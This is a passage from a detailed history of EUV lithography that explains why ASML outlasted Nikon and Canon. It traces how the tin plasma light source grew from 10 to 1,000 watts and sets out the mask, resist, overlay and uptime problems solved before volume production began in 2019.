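Multipatterning further postponed the need for EUV. In the opening talk at the industry's main lithography conference in 2010, Kazuo Ushida, the president of Nikon's American lithography subsidiary, said he expected EUV to be too late for many chipmakers' plans for a half-pitch of 22 nanometres, according to Nikon's summary. Nikon's previous immersion scanner had already printed 20 nanometres with double patterning. Ushida had a commercial interest in the forecast, but it was right and, if anything, too optimistic about EUV. Intel's director of lithography said in February 2011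 that EUV was already late for the design rules of Intel's "10-nanometre" generation, eeNews Europe reported.

The same delay increased sales of immersion scanners. A layer that needs two exposures takes about twice as much scanner time, so a chipmaker that put off EUV had to buy more of these older machines. Higashikawa gives the price of the newest as 4 to 5 billion yen, eight times that of the simplest scanners still on sale. By 2011 ASML had higher sales than any other maker of chip equipment. The delay hurt every company with an EUV programme, but only ASML was earning enough from immersion scanners to keep paying for one.

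### The machines each company built

Nikon was confident at first. It had done basic EUV research for more than ten years and set up a separate development department in January 2003. That year Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to secure its commitment to EUV. In January 2004 Nikon (2004) announced that it saw "no major hurdles", would begin full-scale product development and planned to launch a machine by 2006.

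The Japanese programme produced two EUV machines, one from each company. Canon's, presented in Uzawa (2006), was the Small Field Exposure Tool. It had an NA of 0.30 but exposed an area of only 0.6 by 0.2 millimetres, about one seven-thousandth of a full field. That was large enough to test resists and masks but too small to print a chip. Canon planned to build a full-field machine next.

Nikon's machine, the EUV1, was a full-field scanner with an NA of 0.25. *Components Business*, Ohmura's 2022 presentation to Nikon's investors, says that it went to Selete in 2007 and resolved 16-nanometre lines with a special mask. Silicon Semiconductor puts the shipment in late 2008. Nikon had also intended to send one to Intel, but in early 2011 eeNews Europe reported that the second machine was at Nikon's headquarters. Intel did test the EUV1, and an Intel engineer presented results at Nikon's conference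 that year.

In August 2006 ASML announced that it had shipped two alpha demo tools, which it called the industry's first full-field EUV systems (ASML 2006). One went to a state university college in Albany, New York, and the other to IMEC, a research centre in Belgium. ASML, which would later have the whole market, was between one and a little over two years ahead at this stage, depending on which date for the EUV1 is right.

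The alpha demo tools needed about 21 hours to expose one wafer, so one running nonstop would have finished around 400 in a year. Nikon designed its 2009 immersion scanner to expose about 400 wafers in two hours. *Today and Future of High Power EUV Source* (Mizoguchi, 2025) gives the design power of the alpha tools' light source as only about 10 watts.

The machines were slow, but the research centres could still learn from them. The Albany college made the first full-field EUV test chips on its tool in 2008, and both centres could study masks and resists on a machine like the one factories would eventually buy. ASML also had an order from a chipmaker for the next model soon after the shipments, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML, industry partners advance EUV development*. Nikon never reached that stage, and in early 2011 it still had two research machines and no EUV product.

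ASML delivered its first pre-production machine, the NXE:3100, to a Samsung research facility in South Korea in 2010. Hofman reports that it produced its first light there on Christmas Eve. By then the price had reached $120 million. In 2001 toolmakers had quoted $15 to $20 million, and EUV's supporters had dismissed an estimate of $40 million as too high.

### Two quiet exits

Accounts of when Canon left differ mainly because it withdrew gradually. Hasegawa, Uzawa and colleagues (2009), in *Development Status of Canon's Full-Field EUV Tool*, were still reporting on the project in February 2009. VerWey, relying on a press report from September, says Canon had left by the end of that year. The decision, or at least the news of it, therefore seems to have come between February and September. Canon was then cutting 700 jobs in its chip-equipment business, and demand for its office machines had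 collapsed in the financial crisis. Van Gerven thinks Canon was never a serious contender in EUV. That seems fair for the later years, since Canon had no immersion scanner and therefore few customers who would naturally buy an EUV machine next.

Nikon's exit is better documented. The crisis had hurt Nikon too, and in February 2009 it postponed a building for making immersion scanners because demand had fallen sharply (Nikon, 2009). But it kept working on EUV. Nikon's *LithoVision Presentations Highlight EUV HVM Challenges* describes progress in early 2011 on the optics of a production machine with an NA above 0.4, meant for half-pitches of 16 to 11 nanometres. Intel was still considering both Nikon and ASML as suppliers.

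Nikon stopped developing EUV scanners later in 2011. Ohmura attributes this to the "enormous investments required". Mizoguchi, who worked on Japan's own EUV light source, adds that state funding for exposure machines ran out in March 2011, while ASML was gaining in DUV, and that private companies could not keep investing in something so far from sale. The two explanations are compatible, although Ohmura's comes from Nikon itself, eleven years later. The exit attracted so little attention that an analyst quoted in Silicon Semiconductor in 2012 still described EUV as the field where Nikon or Canon might regain the lead.

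Nikon kept some of its knowledge. It now sells EUV-related components and has called them one of the main sources of growth in its parts business. But Mizoguchi writes that ten years of publicly funded work on EUV scanners was scattered. ASML supplied Japan's first EUV scanners for volume production, which arrived at the chipmaker Rapidus in 2024.

### The customers pay

ASML was also struggling with the cost. VerWey describes it as strapped for cash just as chipmakers were evaluating the first machines. ASML was the largest company in its industry, so its shortage of cash suggests that EUV still needed a lot of money.

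In July 2012 ASML invited its most important customers to invest. Intel committed about $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC about $1 billion each. Higashikawa separates the sums by what they paid for:

- $4.76 billion bought shares: 15 percent of ASML for Intel, 5 percent for TSMC and 3 percent for Samsung.
- $1.69 billion went towards research and development.

So only about a quarter of the headline figure was research money, or about $340 million a year over the programme's five years. The three companies had good reason to pay. Once Nikon had stopped developing EUV tools, they had no second supplier if ASML failed, and would have had to rely on ever more multipatterning. They would also share in ASML's profits if it succeeded. Soon afterwards ASML bought Cymer, the American company that was developing its light source.

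### Why ASML and not Nikon

The American refusal to license Japanese toolmakers hurt Nikon by cutting it off from the best-funded research programme and from an early partnership with Intel. But Nikon still had a working full-field scanner within about two years of ASML's, and Intel later lent it money and tested its machine. The exclusion probably made Nikon's programme slower and more expensive, but probably didn't determine its outcome.

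Cost is a stronger explanation than a related one, that ASML bought its parts from specialists while the Japanese companies made theirs in-house. Canon and Nikon were each funding their own EUV scanner development from sales that shrank as ASML's grew. The difference in sourcing was only partly real. ASML got its mirrors from Zeiss, whereas Ohmura lists coatings, mirror polishing, measurement and contamination control among the things Nikon developed for EUV. But the Japanese machines used light sources from two other companies, Ushio and Komatsu, and there is little sign that Nikon's optics were the weak point.

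Customers seem to have mattered more. In 1987 five of the world's ten largest chipmakers were Japanese, including the top three. By 2011 the only Japanese companies in the top ten were Toshiba and Renesas. Higashikawa points out that Japanese chipmakers were late to invest in factories for 30-centimetre wafers, while Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers invested early and bought from ASML. ASML's TWINSCAN machines were also more productive because they measured one wafer while exposing another. So ASML was selling to the companies that would later need EUV most and could help pay for it.

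Both Japanese insiders give money as the reason Canon and Nikon stopped. Canon in particular was a large company with profitable cameras and printers and could have kept spending, but it was unlikely to earn a return. A maker with a fifth of the immersion market, or none of it, could expect to sell few EUV machines even if they worked.

The timing made it harder for Canon and Nikon to decide whether to turn their research machines into products. They faced this decision during the crisis of 2008 and 2009, and Japan's public funding ended before demand had fully recovered.

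Luck played a part too. ASML had backed electron beams and 157-nanometre light as well as EUV, so its early judgement was not obviously better than Nikon's. As late as 2012, the light sources in its pre-production machines gave 7 to 10 watts instead of the planned 100. If their power had not risen, Nikon's decision to stop would now look prudent.

The Japanese case shows that a follower would need more than experience and public money. Nikon had installed more than 7,200 lithography machines by 2004 and could buy parts from almost anywhere, but it did not produce a commercial EUV scanner. However, Nikon stopped for commercial reasons. A government that wants its own machines for security can accept losses that Nikon's shareholders would not, provided that it keeps paying for longer than Japan's government did.

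Nikon set up its EUV department in 2003, after a decade of basic research, and took four to six years to deliver a full-field research machine. Neither Nikon nor Canon attempted the long final stage of making an EUV scanner fast and reliable, so it is unknown how long that stage would have taken them.

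## Making the light source strong enough, 2000 to 2017 and since

When Nikon stopped developing EUV scanners in 2011, the light sources in ASML's machines produced about 10 watts of EUV light. Volume production needed about 250 watts, which ASML first demonstrated in 2017. The weak source also held up work on masks and resist, because chipmakers could expose too few wafers to learn much about either. In IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography's Prospects Are Brightening* (2016), Greg McIntyre of IMEC said the rise in power had spurred work on the other parts.

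### How much light a wafer needs

A resist needs a certain dose, or energy per unit of area, to record a pattern. ASML uses 20 millijoules per square centimetre when it tests the speed of its scanners. A wafer 30 centimetres across has an area of about 707 square centimetres, so exposing all of it takes

707 × 0.020 ≈ 14 joules

This would warm a teaspoon of water by less than one degree. The difficulty is getting it through the mirrors fast enough.

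At 125 wafers an hour, the scanner has 28.8 seconds for each wafer, some of which it spends moving between fields and swapping wafers. Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, say the light is typically on for 60 percent of the time, which would be about 17 seconds here. Delivering 14 joules in 17 seconds takes about 0.8 watts at the wafer.

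Fomenkov and colleagues, who worked for ASML and its subsidiary Cymer, calculate that 0.55 watts at the wafer requires more than 200 watts from the source, so only about 0.28 percent of the light arrives. At that rate, 0.8 watts at the wafer would take nearly 300 watts from the source. If reflection off the eleven mirrors were the only loss, about 2 percent of the light would get through, and a 40-watt source would be enough. Filters, residual gas and slightly mismatched coatings probably account for the difference.

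Later scanners wasted less light. *EUV Source for High Volume Manufacturing* (Fomenkov, 2017) reports a test in which 207 watts were enough for 126 wafers an hour, which implies that about 0.4 percent of the light reached the wafer. The requirement was therefore between 200 and 300 watts, and chipmakers had long asked for 250, according to EE Times' *ASML Claims Major EUV Milestone*. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, a 2018 Photonics Spectra article by ASML engineers, puts the minimum for 125 wafers an hour at 205 watts, which leaves the rest of the 250 for later gains in speed. ASML's interviewee in Trumpf's *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips* called 125 the "magic number", a figure that came from cost.

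On these figures, each wafer takes about 11.5 seconds of movement and handling, however bright the source is. With a 10-watt source, exposure would take another six minutes, so the scanner would finish about ten wafers an hour. Going from 250 to 500 watts raises throughput by less than 40 percent, because movement and handling by then take up much of the time. Extra power raised throughput most at the low levels where ASML was stuck until about 2014.

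### Xenon or tin, discharge or laser

EUV light comes from atoms that have lost many of their electrons, which requires a very hot plasma. No lamp emits useful amounts of this light, so engineers had to choose which material to heat and how.

Xenon was the cleaner material because it is a gas and doesn't stick to mirrors. The American test stand used it, but converted only about 0.1 percent of the laser's energy into usable light. The mirrors work best close to 13.5 nanometres, while xenon radiates most strongly near 11, and its light at 13.5 comes mainly from atoms that have lost exactly ten electrons. Tin atoms that have lost anywhere from about 8 to 14 electrons all emit close to 13.5 nanometres. But tin is a metal and coats whatever it lands on.

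The simpler heating method was an electric discharge, a strong current passed through vapour between two electrodes. In the early 2000s this seemed the most promising approach, according to Laser Focus World. The German company Xtreme Technologies was still pursuing it in 2013. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab* describes the company's source, in which a laser pulse set off a discharge between two wheels coated with liquid tin. But electrodes have to be close to the plasma, where they wear out and block some of the light. A laser can heat a free droplet in the vacuum, which leaves room for a large mirror beside it. ASML chose the laser because it promised less downtime for maintenance and could be scaled to higher power, according to the company's *Our business strategy*.

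Making the plasma bigger would not have helped a weak source much, because a scanner's optics can use light only from a very small spot. Fomenkov and colleagues give the limit as 1 to 3.3 mm²·sr, which is the plasma's area multiplied by the solid angle, in steradians (sr), over which the mirror collects its light. A plasma 0.4 millimetres across, with a mirror that covers 5.5 steradians, comes to about 0.7. The extra light had to come from a hotter and better-shaped plasma of about the same size.

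The choice of laser was less obvious. A laser beam can penetrate a plasma only up to a certain density, and this limit falls with the square of the wavelength. Carbon dioxide lasers emit at 10.6 micrometres, ten times the wavelength of common solid-state lasers, so they heat plasma that is a hundred times less dense and reabsorbs less of its own EUV light. Factories were also already using carbon dioxide lasers of several kilowatts to cut steel. According to *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019), the decision to develop this laser with tin for industrial use was made in 2006.

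Developers had meanwhile been reducing the amount of tin (or other fuel) that each pulse struck, because fuel that doesn't emit light becomes debris. They went from rotating solid cylinders to thin tapes, sprays, liquid jets and finally single droplets.

### How the tin source works

The source melts tin, filters it and uses gas pressure to force it through a nozzle. Vibrations break the jet into tiny droplets, and about a hundred of these merge in flight to form each larger droplet. In the 250-watt source, the merged droplets were about 27 micrometres across, a third of the width of a human hair, and 50,000 of them passed every second at about 80 metres per second. Each weighed less than a ten-millionth of a gram, but the source used about 300 grams of tin a day.

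A tin droplet is much smaller than the main laser beam, so most of a pulse aimed straight at it would miss. A weaker pulse, the pre-pulse, therefore hits the droplet first, flattening and spreading it into a disc or a thin cloud about 400 micrometres across, matching the width of the main beam. The main pulse then heats the tin to around 220,000 degrees Celsius, and the resulting plasma emits a flash of EUV light in all directions.

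A curved mirror called the collector catches part of the flash and focuses it through a small opening into the scanner. The laser beam reaches the tin through a hole in the middle of this mirror. Engineers measure source power where the light enters the scanner, after the collector's losses but before the scanner's.

The collector sits close to an exploding metal, so the chamber contains hydrogen at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The gas slows fast tin ions before they can damage the coating and carries heat away. The plasma also splits some hydrogen molecules into single atoms, which react with tin on the mirror:

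Sn + 4 H → SnH₄

The product, stannane, is a gas that pumps can remove. But it can break up on the way out and leave its tin on another surface, so the hydrogen has to flow quickly. Hydrogen also absorbs EUV light, and designers accept a loss of 20 to 30 percent in exchange for the protection it provides.

In Fomenkov's figures for the 250-watt source, the laser put 21.5 kilowatts on the droplets, and 6 percent of that, about 1,290 watts, became usable EUV light. The collector reflected an average of 41 percent, or 530 watts. With a tenth kept in reserve, about 475 watts should have remained, nearly twice the actual output. Much of the difference was light that the hydrogen absorbed or that missed the collector. The whole system needs a megawatt of electricity to put about one watt on the wafer.

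The reserve is necessary because the flashes vary in brightness. Resist tolerates only small errors in dose, and the source has to keep its share of the error below half a percent. It therefore runs below full power, so that stronger flashes can make up for weak ones. The reserve has to be larger when the flashes vary more.

### From 10 watts to 250

Cymer, a San Diego company that made lasers for DUV scanners, developed the light source. According to *Trumpf and the Laser Inside Every EUV Machine* (Frontier | Winston, 2026), Cymer went to Trumpf in 2005 for a pulsed carbon dioxide laser with a higher power and repetition rate than any laser built until then. Peter Leibinger, who ran Trumpf's laser business, gave the project a 5 percent chance of commercial success but approved it. VerWey reports that Intel put $20 million into Cymer to keep it going. By 2007 Cymer was promoting a 30-watt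 source, which Laser Focus World describes as rather unstable.

The sources in ASML's first pre-production machines were weaker than that. Each tin droplet acted as one of the laser's mirrors. When it drifted into the right place, it completed the laser and triggered the pulse that destroyed the droplet. This solved the timing problem, but the engineers couldn't control the shape of the pulse, and stray reflections drained the laser's energy before the droplet arrived. About 8 kilowatts reached the tin, only 0.8 percent of that became EUV light, and the source had to hold nearly half of its output in reserve.

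The table below compares targets with results. From 2011 on, it includes only power that met the dose requirements, which Fomenkov and colleagues define as meeting them for at least an hour. It therefore omits Cymer's 30 watts of 2007. Newer claims, such as the 15 watts in Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, are hard to compare with these results without knowing how steadily the source ran.

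| Year | Target | Achieved | What the gain came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | Enough for 10 wafers an hour | About 2.5 W, American test stand | Stronger laser, denser xenon spray |
| 2011 | 100 W | 10 W, at customers | Tin droplets and a carbon dioxide laser |
| 2012 | 250 W "next year" | 30 W, in development | A separate seed laser to time and shape the pulse |
| 2013 | 250 W | 50 to 55 W, in development | Pre-pulse |
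| 2014 | 70 to 75 W from the new model | Over 40 W by mid-year, later 80 and 100 W | Fourth amplifier; mirrors instead of lenses to focus the laser |
| Early 2016 | 250 W by the end of the year | About 200 W, in development | Stronger seed laser and amplifiers |
| 2017 | 250 W | 250 W, first shipments at the end of the year | Better isolation of the laser, target shape and dose control |

ASML reached 250 watts in 2017, four years later than it had once expected. Michael Lercel, who worked at Cymer before becoming a marketing director at ASML, joked that year that the goal had always been "next year". According to Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017), Stefan Wurm of SEMATECH admitted in 2013 that the source had turned out much harder than expected. Forecasts became more accurate as the source got closer to 250 watts, and the early 2016 forecast was wrong by only about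 half a year.

Between 2011 and 2017, the source's EUV power rose 25-fold. The largest contribution by far came from conversion efficiency, the share of laser energy that becomes usable EUV light, which rose from 0.8 to 6 percent, a factor of 7.5. The laser power that reached the tin rose by a factor of 2.7, and the smaller reserve contributed another 1.6. Together these would give a factor of 33, so the source must have lost some of the gain elsewhere. In 2013 Cymer had expected to need a 43-kilowatt laser for 250 watts of EUV. The source that reached 250 watts needed a far less powerful laser, even allowing for laser light lost on the way to the tin.

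The pre-pulse made most of this possible. Adding a seed laser alone had raised conversion to only about 1 percent, while the first machines with a pre-pulse reached 2.5 percent. Cymer had presented early pre-pulse results in 2011, but engineers spent the following years working out how the tin should be spread when the main pulse arrived. They moved from a flat disc to a thinner cloud, which absorbed the laser's energy throughout its volume and let more of the tin emit light. The cloud also produced slower ions, which helped protect the collector. Lercel credited the fast progress of 2015 and 2016 to a better understanding of the plasma, gained from experiments and modelling. One of the modelling programs was HYDRA, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had written for laser fusion research.

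ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer in late 2012 and completed the purchase in May 2013. According to Laser Focus World, ASML wanted faster progress and control over its only supplier. Other developers were further behind. Gigaphoton, the Japanese source maker, reported an average of 10 watts in 2013, when Cymer had 55.

It's hard to say how much the purchase sped up development. Cymer had already invented the pre-pulse source and was running it at about 50 watts, so the approach had not failed when ASML bought the company. But the remaining work involved the laser, the plasma, the collector and the scanner at once, and after 2013 one company was responsible for all of it except the parts that Trumpf and Zeiss made. Power rose five-fold over the next four years.

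### The laser's own reflections

Trumpf's laser begins with pulses of a few watts and amplifies them more than 10,000 times. A preamplifier brings them to about 100 watts, and four large amplifiers provide the remaining amplification. These are tubes of fast-flowing carbon dioxide mixed with nitrogen and helium. Ordinary windows would overheat in a beam this strong, so Trumpf uses synthetic diamond, which absorbs very little of the beam and conducts heat well. The laser stands on the floor below the scanner, and its beam travels through up to 30 metres of pipe. The laser weighs more than 10 tonnes, has 450,000 parts and takes about ten weeks to assemble.

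Reflections were the hardest problem in the laser. Some of the light bounces off the tin plasma back into the amplifiers, which strengthen it just as they do the original pulse. With so much gain, even a faint reflection can make the laser start firing on its own and use up energy meant for the next pulse. Adding amplifiers makes this worse, so for a while, making the laser more powerful also made it less stable.

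Trumpf filed a patent in December 2013 on a way to isolate the stages from each other. Frontier | Winston credits the resulting module with roughly doubling the EUV light from each shot. Fomenkov's figures for the improved isolation imply a slightly smaller gain of about 70 percent in usable power, because the average flash rose from 3.9 to 5.1 millijoules and the necessary reserve fell from about 30 percent to 10. At 50,000 flashes a second, 5.1 millijoules per flash gives 255 watts, so this step brought the source from well short of the goal to within reach of it.

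By 2017 Trumpf had spent about €250 million on EUV and had about 350 people in the subsidiary that built the laser, around 40 of them stationed at ASML. *Trumpf builds EUV moat with 40 years of chip tech* (Kuo, 2026) reports that the company attributes its position to more than 40 years of research and development and more than 20 years of work with ASML. As a supplier, Trumpf has good reason to make its lead sound as long as possible. Counting only the EUV laser, it took 12 years to get from Cymer's first approach to a 250-watt source, and Trumpf already made industrial carbon dioxide lasers when that work began.

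### How long the collector lasts

A strong source is of little use if it ruins its collector, the large, expensive mirror that sits closer to the plasma than any other optical part. Each layer of tin on the mirror reduces the source's usable power.

Fomenkov gives its decline as the percentage of reflectivity lost per billion pulses. A source firing continuously at 50,000 pulses a second produces a billion pulses in about five and a half hours. The next table converts his figures into days of continuous firing.

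| Scanner | Source power | Loss per billion pulses | Firing time until 10% is lost | Time to replace the collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B | 80 W | 0.6% | About 4 days | 120 hours |
| NXE:3350B | 125 W | 0.4% | About 6 days | 50 hours |
| NXE:3400B | 250 W | 0.15% | About 15 days | 28 hours |

In the first of these machines, the collector mirror lost a tenth of its reflectivity in less time than it took to replace. Chipmakers could run a collector for longer if they accepted fewer wafers an hour. Stronger plasma should do more damage, yet the reflectivity lost per pulse later fell to a quarter while power tripled. Better control of the hydrogen flow, cleaning inside the machine and the gentler tin cloud all helped.

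The industry's original target was for the most critical parts to last 30,000 hours. By 2017 collectors could survive more than 100 billion pulses before losing half their reflectivity, which is about 560 hours of continuous firing, or 2 percent of the target. EUV went into volume production anyway, partly because ASML made replacement much faster. In 2019 ASML introduced a source chamber with separate doors for the collector and for servicing, and cut the time to swap a collector to less than eight hours.

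The droplet generator also wore out. By 2017 it lasted about 780 hours on average, and the best one lasted 2,700. The new chamber could refill the tin while the source was running, whereas earlier models had to stop.

### From 250 watts to 1,000

According to ASML's own history, 250 watts reached production in 2018, a year after the demonstration. The power available to customers doubled about every 18 months from the 10-watt machines of 2011 until 2018, and has grown more slowly since.

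In November 2019 Fomenkov reported 500 watts in bursts of 15 milliseconds, with the source on for only 3 percent of the time. He noted that it had usually taken about two years to turn a research result into a product, but this time it took longer. ASML had a 500-watt prototype in 2022. Two years later, *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput* (Hummler, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presented the source for the NXE:3800E scanner. The source gives more than 500 watts, and the scanner exposes 60 more wafers an hour than its predecessor. The paper attributes the gain to a stronger laser and to improvements in the droplet generator, the collector and the control of the plasma.

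As of February 2026, ASML's strongest industrial source produced 600 watts (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*). The newer scanners, with a numerical aperture of 0.55, use this source. The NXE:3800E processes about 220 wafers an hour.

ASML's most powerful demonstration reached 1,000 watts in April 2025 at its site near San Diego, and the company announced it the following February. The source fires at 100,000 droplets a second instead of 60,000, which accounts for most of the gain over a 500-watt source. Each flash also has to be about a fifth stronger. Two pre-pulses now flatten the tin droplet and then thin it out. Both come from lasers with a wavelength of about 1 micrometre, so the carbon dioxide laser supplies only the main pulse.

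The higher rate makes it harder to keep the droplets well apart, which ASML has to do because each explosion pushes on the next droplet in line. When droplets travel at 80 metres per second and the nozzle releases 50,000 a second, the gap between them is 1.6 millimetres. At 100,000 a second, they have to fly twice as fast to keep the same gap, which requires much higher gas pressure behind the nozzle.

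CGTN's *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips* (2026) reports that Michael Purvis, who leads the technical work on the source, said the system could produce 1,000 watts under the conditions customers require. He saw a reasonably clear path to 1,500 watts and no fundamental obstacle to 2,000. This appears to be a stronger result than the short bursts of 2019, but it isn't a product yet. An ASML spokesperson told van Gerven that nothing more stood in the way of industrialising it, while Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech, plans to increase speed* reports that the droplet generator is still in development and years from sale. Both can be true if only ordinary engineering remains, but ASML's record suggests that this can take a long time.

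ASML expects customers to process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030. A brighter source alone can't achieve that. If handling still took 11.5 seconds per wafer, as in the calculation for the 2017 machine, even an infinitely bright source would allow only 313 wafers an hour. Tom's Hardware lists faster mask and wafer stages among the necessary changes, along with changes to the projection optics, resists and pellicles.

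Other companies propose replacing the tin source, for example with particle accelerators, but ASML is staying with laser-produced plasma, according to *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (Shilov, September 2026). Trumpf's next laser for laser-produced plasma sources, which weighs more than 20 tonnes, went into series production in 2026.

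## From pre-production machines to volume production, 2010 to 2026

ASML delivered its first pre-production EUV scanner in December 2010, and the first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in August 2019. The weak light source accounts for most of that time. From 2017 ASML was shipping scanners with enough power, or nearly enough, but chipmakers still needed about two years to release products made with them. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme, told Hofman that customers took one or two chip generations to mature the technology after its "launch". They had to make masks, resists and design software work with the scanner, and a change to any one of these affected the others.

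### From the NXE:3100 to the NXE:3400C

ASML released five models in those nine years. Most of the figures below come from WikiChip, an online chip reference. Doses are in millijoules per square centimetre.

| Model | First shipped | NA | Source power | Wafers an hour | Shipped by end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3100 | 2010 | 0.25 | 10 W | up to 10, at a dose of 10 | 6 |
| NXE:3300B | 2013 | 0.33 | 40 W, later 80 W | up to 50, at a dose of 15 | 8 |
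| NXE:3350B | 2015 | 0.33 | 125 W | roughly 80 at a dose of 20, by calculation | 7 |
| NXE:3400B | 2017 | 0.33 | 200 W, later 250 W | 125, at a dose of 20 | 45 |
| NXE:3400C | 2019 | 0.33 | about 250 W | 170, at a dose of 20 | 9 |

The throughput figures understate the progress because the early ones are based on very sensitive resists. At a dose of 20 mJ/cm², the NXE:3100 would have processed only about five wafers an hour, so the NXE:3400C was more than 30 times as fast.

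For years, chipmakers also had very few machines to learn on. ASML shipped two EUV scanners in 2015 and five in 2016. The NXE:3300B had new projection optics with a larger NA, so some of what chipmakers had learned about printing on the NXE:3100 no longer applied.

ASML dates the turning point to 2016, when customers began ordering the NXE:3400 in batches. According to WikiChip, unfilled orders rose from 8 machines to 18 that year, before anyone had demonstrated a 250-watt source. Chipmakers were committing billions to a machine that did not yet meet its specification. ASML then shipped fewer machines than planned three years in a row: 10 instead of 12 in 2017, 18 instead of 20 in 2018, and 26 instead of 30 in 2019.

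### Flaws in a mask that is also a mirror

If a particle one nanometre high is on the blank plate when the mask maker deposits the reflecting films, the films bulge over it. Light reflected from the bulge travels two nanometres less than the light next to it, a difference of 15 percent of an EUV wavelength, which is enough to disturb the image. A bulge 3.4 nanometres high puts the light half a wavelength out of step, so it largely cancels the light around it and a bright spot on the mask prints dark.

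Such flaws are also hard to find. At 193 nanometres, the same two-nanometre difference is only 1 percent of the wavelength, so a DUV inspection tool can easily miss it. Inspecting the mask with EUV light is the reliable method, but the first commercial instrument that did this for finished masks, made by the Japanese company Lasertec, did not launch until 2019, the year production began. Until then, chipmakers relied on DUV and electron-beam inspection and printed test wafers to look for errors repeated in every field. If a mask maker knows where the flaws in a blank are, it can shift the pattern so that the absorbing film covers them, but this works only when there are few.

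The mask also needed different design software. Light strikes the mask at about 6 degrees from the vertical so that the reflected beam leaves by a different path. At that angle, an absorbing film 60 nanometres thick casts a shadow of about 13 nanometres on the mask, or 3 nanometres once the optics have shrunk the pattern. Lines that run across the beam therefore print at a different width from lines that run along it. An error of 3 nanometres is large on a 16-nanometre line, so the software has to correct for it before the mask is made.

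Dust was a further problem. The pellicle that protects the mask costs a DUV scanner very little light, but in an EUV scanner the light passes through it twice, once on the way to the mask and once on the way back. Around 2019 the best films let through about 83 percent:

0.83² ≈ 0.69

With such a film, a 250-watt source is as effective as a source of about 172 watts without one, and a scanner rated at 125 wafers an hour slows to about 98. Even a film that passes 90 percent of the light on each of two crossings would lose a fifth of it. The film also has to survive several hundred degrees in a near-vacuum, where there is little gas to carry the heat away, and a stronger source heats it more.

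Chipmakers therefore started production largely without pellicles and relied on keeping the scanner clean. The risk was acceptable for phone processors. A mask holds eight copies of a chip of about 100 square millimetres, so a particle on one copy spoils an eighth of the output until someone notices it. If the mask holds only one very large chip, the particle spoils every chip printed until then.

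### Too few photons

Resist errors come partly from chance, because relatively few photons expose each feature. One EUV photon carries about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre delivers about 14 photons per square nanometre. A contact hole 20 nanometres across receives about 4,300 photons. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, about 850 photons expose the hole.

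The number of photons that arrive varies randomly by about its square root, in this case 29 photons, or 3.4 percent. Because a chip has billions of contacts, even rare, much larger deviations matter. The tolerance that Shintake cites, fewer than three failures in 100 billion, corresponds to a deviation of about 6.5 times the typical one. The process therefore has to produce a good contact even where 22 percent too little light arrives. With DUV light, the same dose would bring 14 times as many photons, and the shortfall would be about 6 percent. These figures leave out the uneven distribution of molecules in the resist, which adds to the variation.

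Doubling the dose of light reduces the random variation by only about 30 percent. It also doubles the exposure time, which would slow the 125-wafer-an-hour scanner to about 78 wafers an hour. Nanowerk's *The long and tortuous path of EUV lithography to full production* (2014) describes line roughness as a trade-off between resolution, resist sensitivity and source brightness. A chipmaker that wanted fewer random errors therefore had to use some of the source power to raise the dose instead of throughput. This is also why ASML's throughput figures, which assume a dose of 20, tend to be higher than what factories get.

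### Lining up with layers from other machines

The patterns that EUV scanners print have to line up with layers printed by DUV scanners. As a rough rule, the overlay error can be at most a quarter to a third of the half-pitch, or 4.5 to 6 nanometres for a half-pitch of 18 nanometres. Mask errors and wafer distortion use up part of that allowance. ASML specified the NXE:3300B to match layers from other machines to within 5 nanometres, which left almost no room for other errors. It specified the NXE:3400B to match them to within 2 nanometres.

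The vacuum makes this harder. Ordinary scanners hold the wafer down by suction, which doesn't work without air pressure above it, so EUV scanners use an electrostatic clamp. Engineers also had to find out which materials they could use, because many release gas in a vacuum, and the gas contaminates the mirrors.

The wafer's temperature must also be controlled, because silicon expands by 2.6 millionths of its length per degree. Warming a 30-centimetre wafer by one degree makes it 780 nanometres wider. ASML's *A 20-year dream becomes reality*, its review of 2019, says the robot arms that bring wafers into the vacuum keep the surface temperature uniform to within two thousandths of a degree. Warming the whole wafer by even that much would widen it by 1.6 nanometres. The scanner can correct for a wafer that has expanded evenly, but distortion from uneven heating is much harder to remove. The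 stage that carries the wafer checks and adjusts its position 20,000 times a second and holds it to within a quarter of a nanometre.

### Keeping the machines running

In early 2014 an EUV scanner that ASML had recently delivered to TSMC broke down and needed extensive repairs, according to Nanowerk. Breakdowns disrupted production more in EUV than in older lithography because factories had so few EUV scanners. A chipmaker that loses one of its two EUV scanners for a week can process only half as many wafers through the EUV layers, and unfinished wafers pile up in front of the remaining scanner.

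Much of the downtime came from the source. In the machines of 2013 and 2014, replacing the collector took 120 hours. Even if a chipmaker replaced it only after every 30 days of use, the scanner could be available at most 86 percent of the time. ASML cut the replacement to 28 hours with the NXE:3400B, which raised the maximum to 96 percent at the same interval. An ASML interviewee told Trumpf in 2018 that this and other source improvements were bringing uptime towards 90 percent.

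According to ASML's 2019 review, the company had demonstrated more than 2,000 wafers a day on the NXE:3400C under the conditions of a memory-chip maker. A machine that processed 170 wafers an hour without stopping would finish 4,080 in a day, about twice as many. Downtime of 10 percent explains only a small part of the gap. A higher dose and time spent waiting for wafers probably account for much of the rest. ASML said that year it was still trying to bring EUV to the maturity of its DUV systems, even though customers were already selling chips made with EUV.

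### Samsung and TSMC start production

Samsung was first with a product, its Galaxy Note10 phones, which went on sale in August 2019 and contained a processor made with EUV at 7 nanometres. TSMC introduced EUV the same year in an improved version of its 7-nanometre process, and began volume production at 5 nanometres in 2020.

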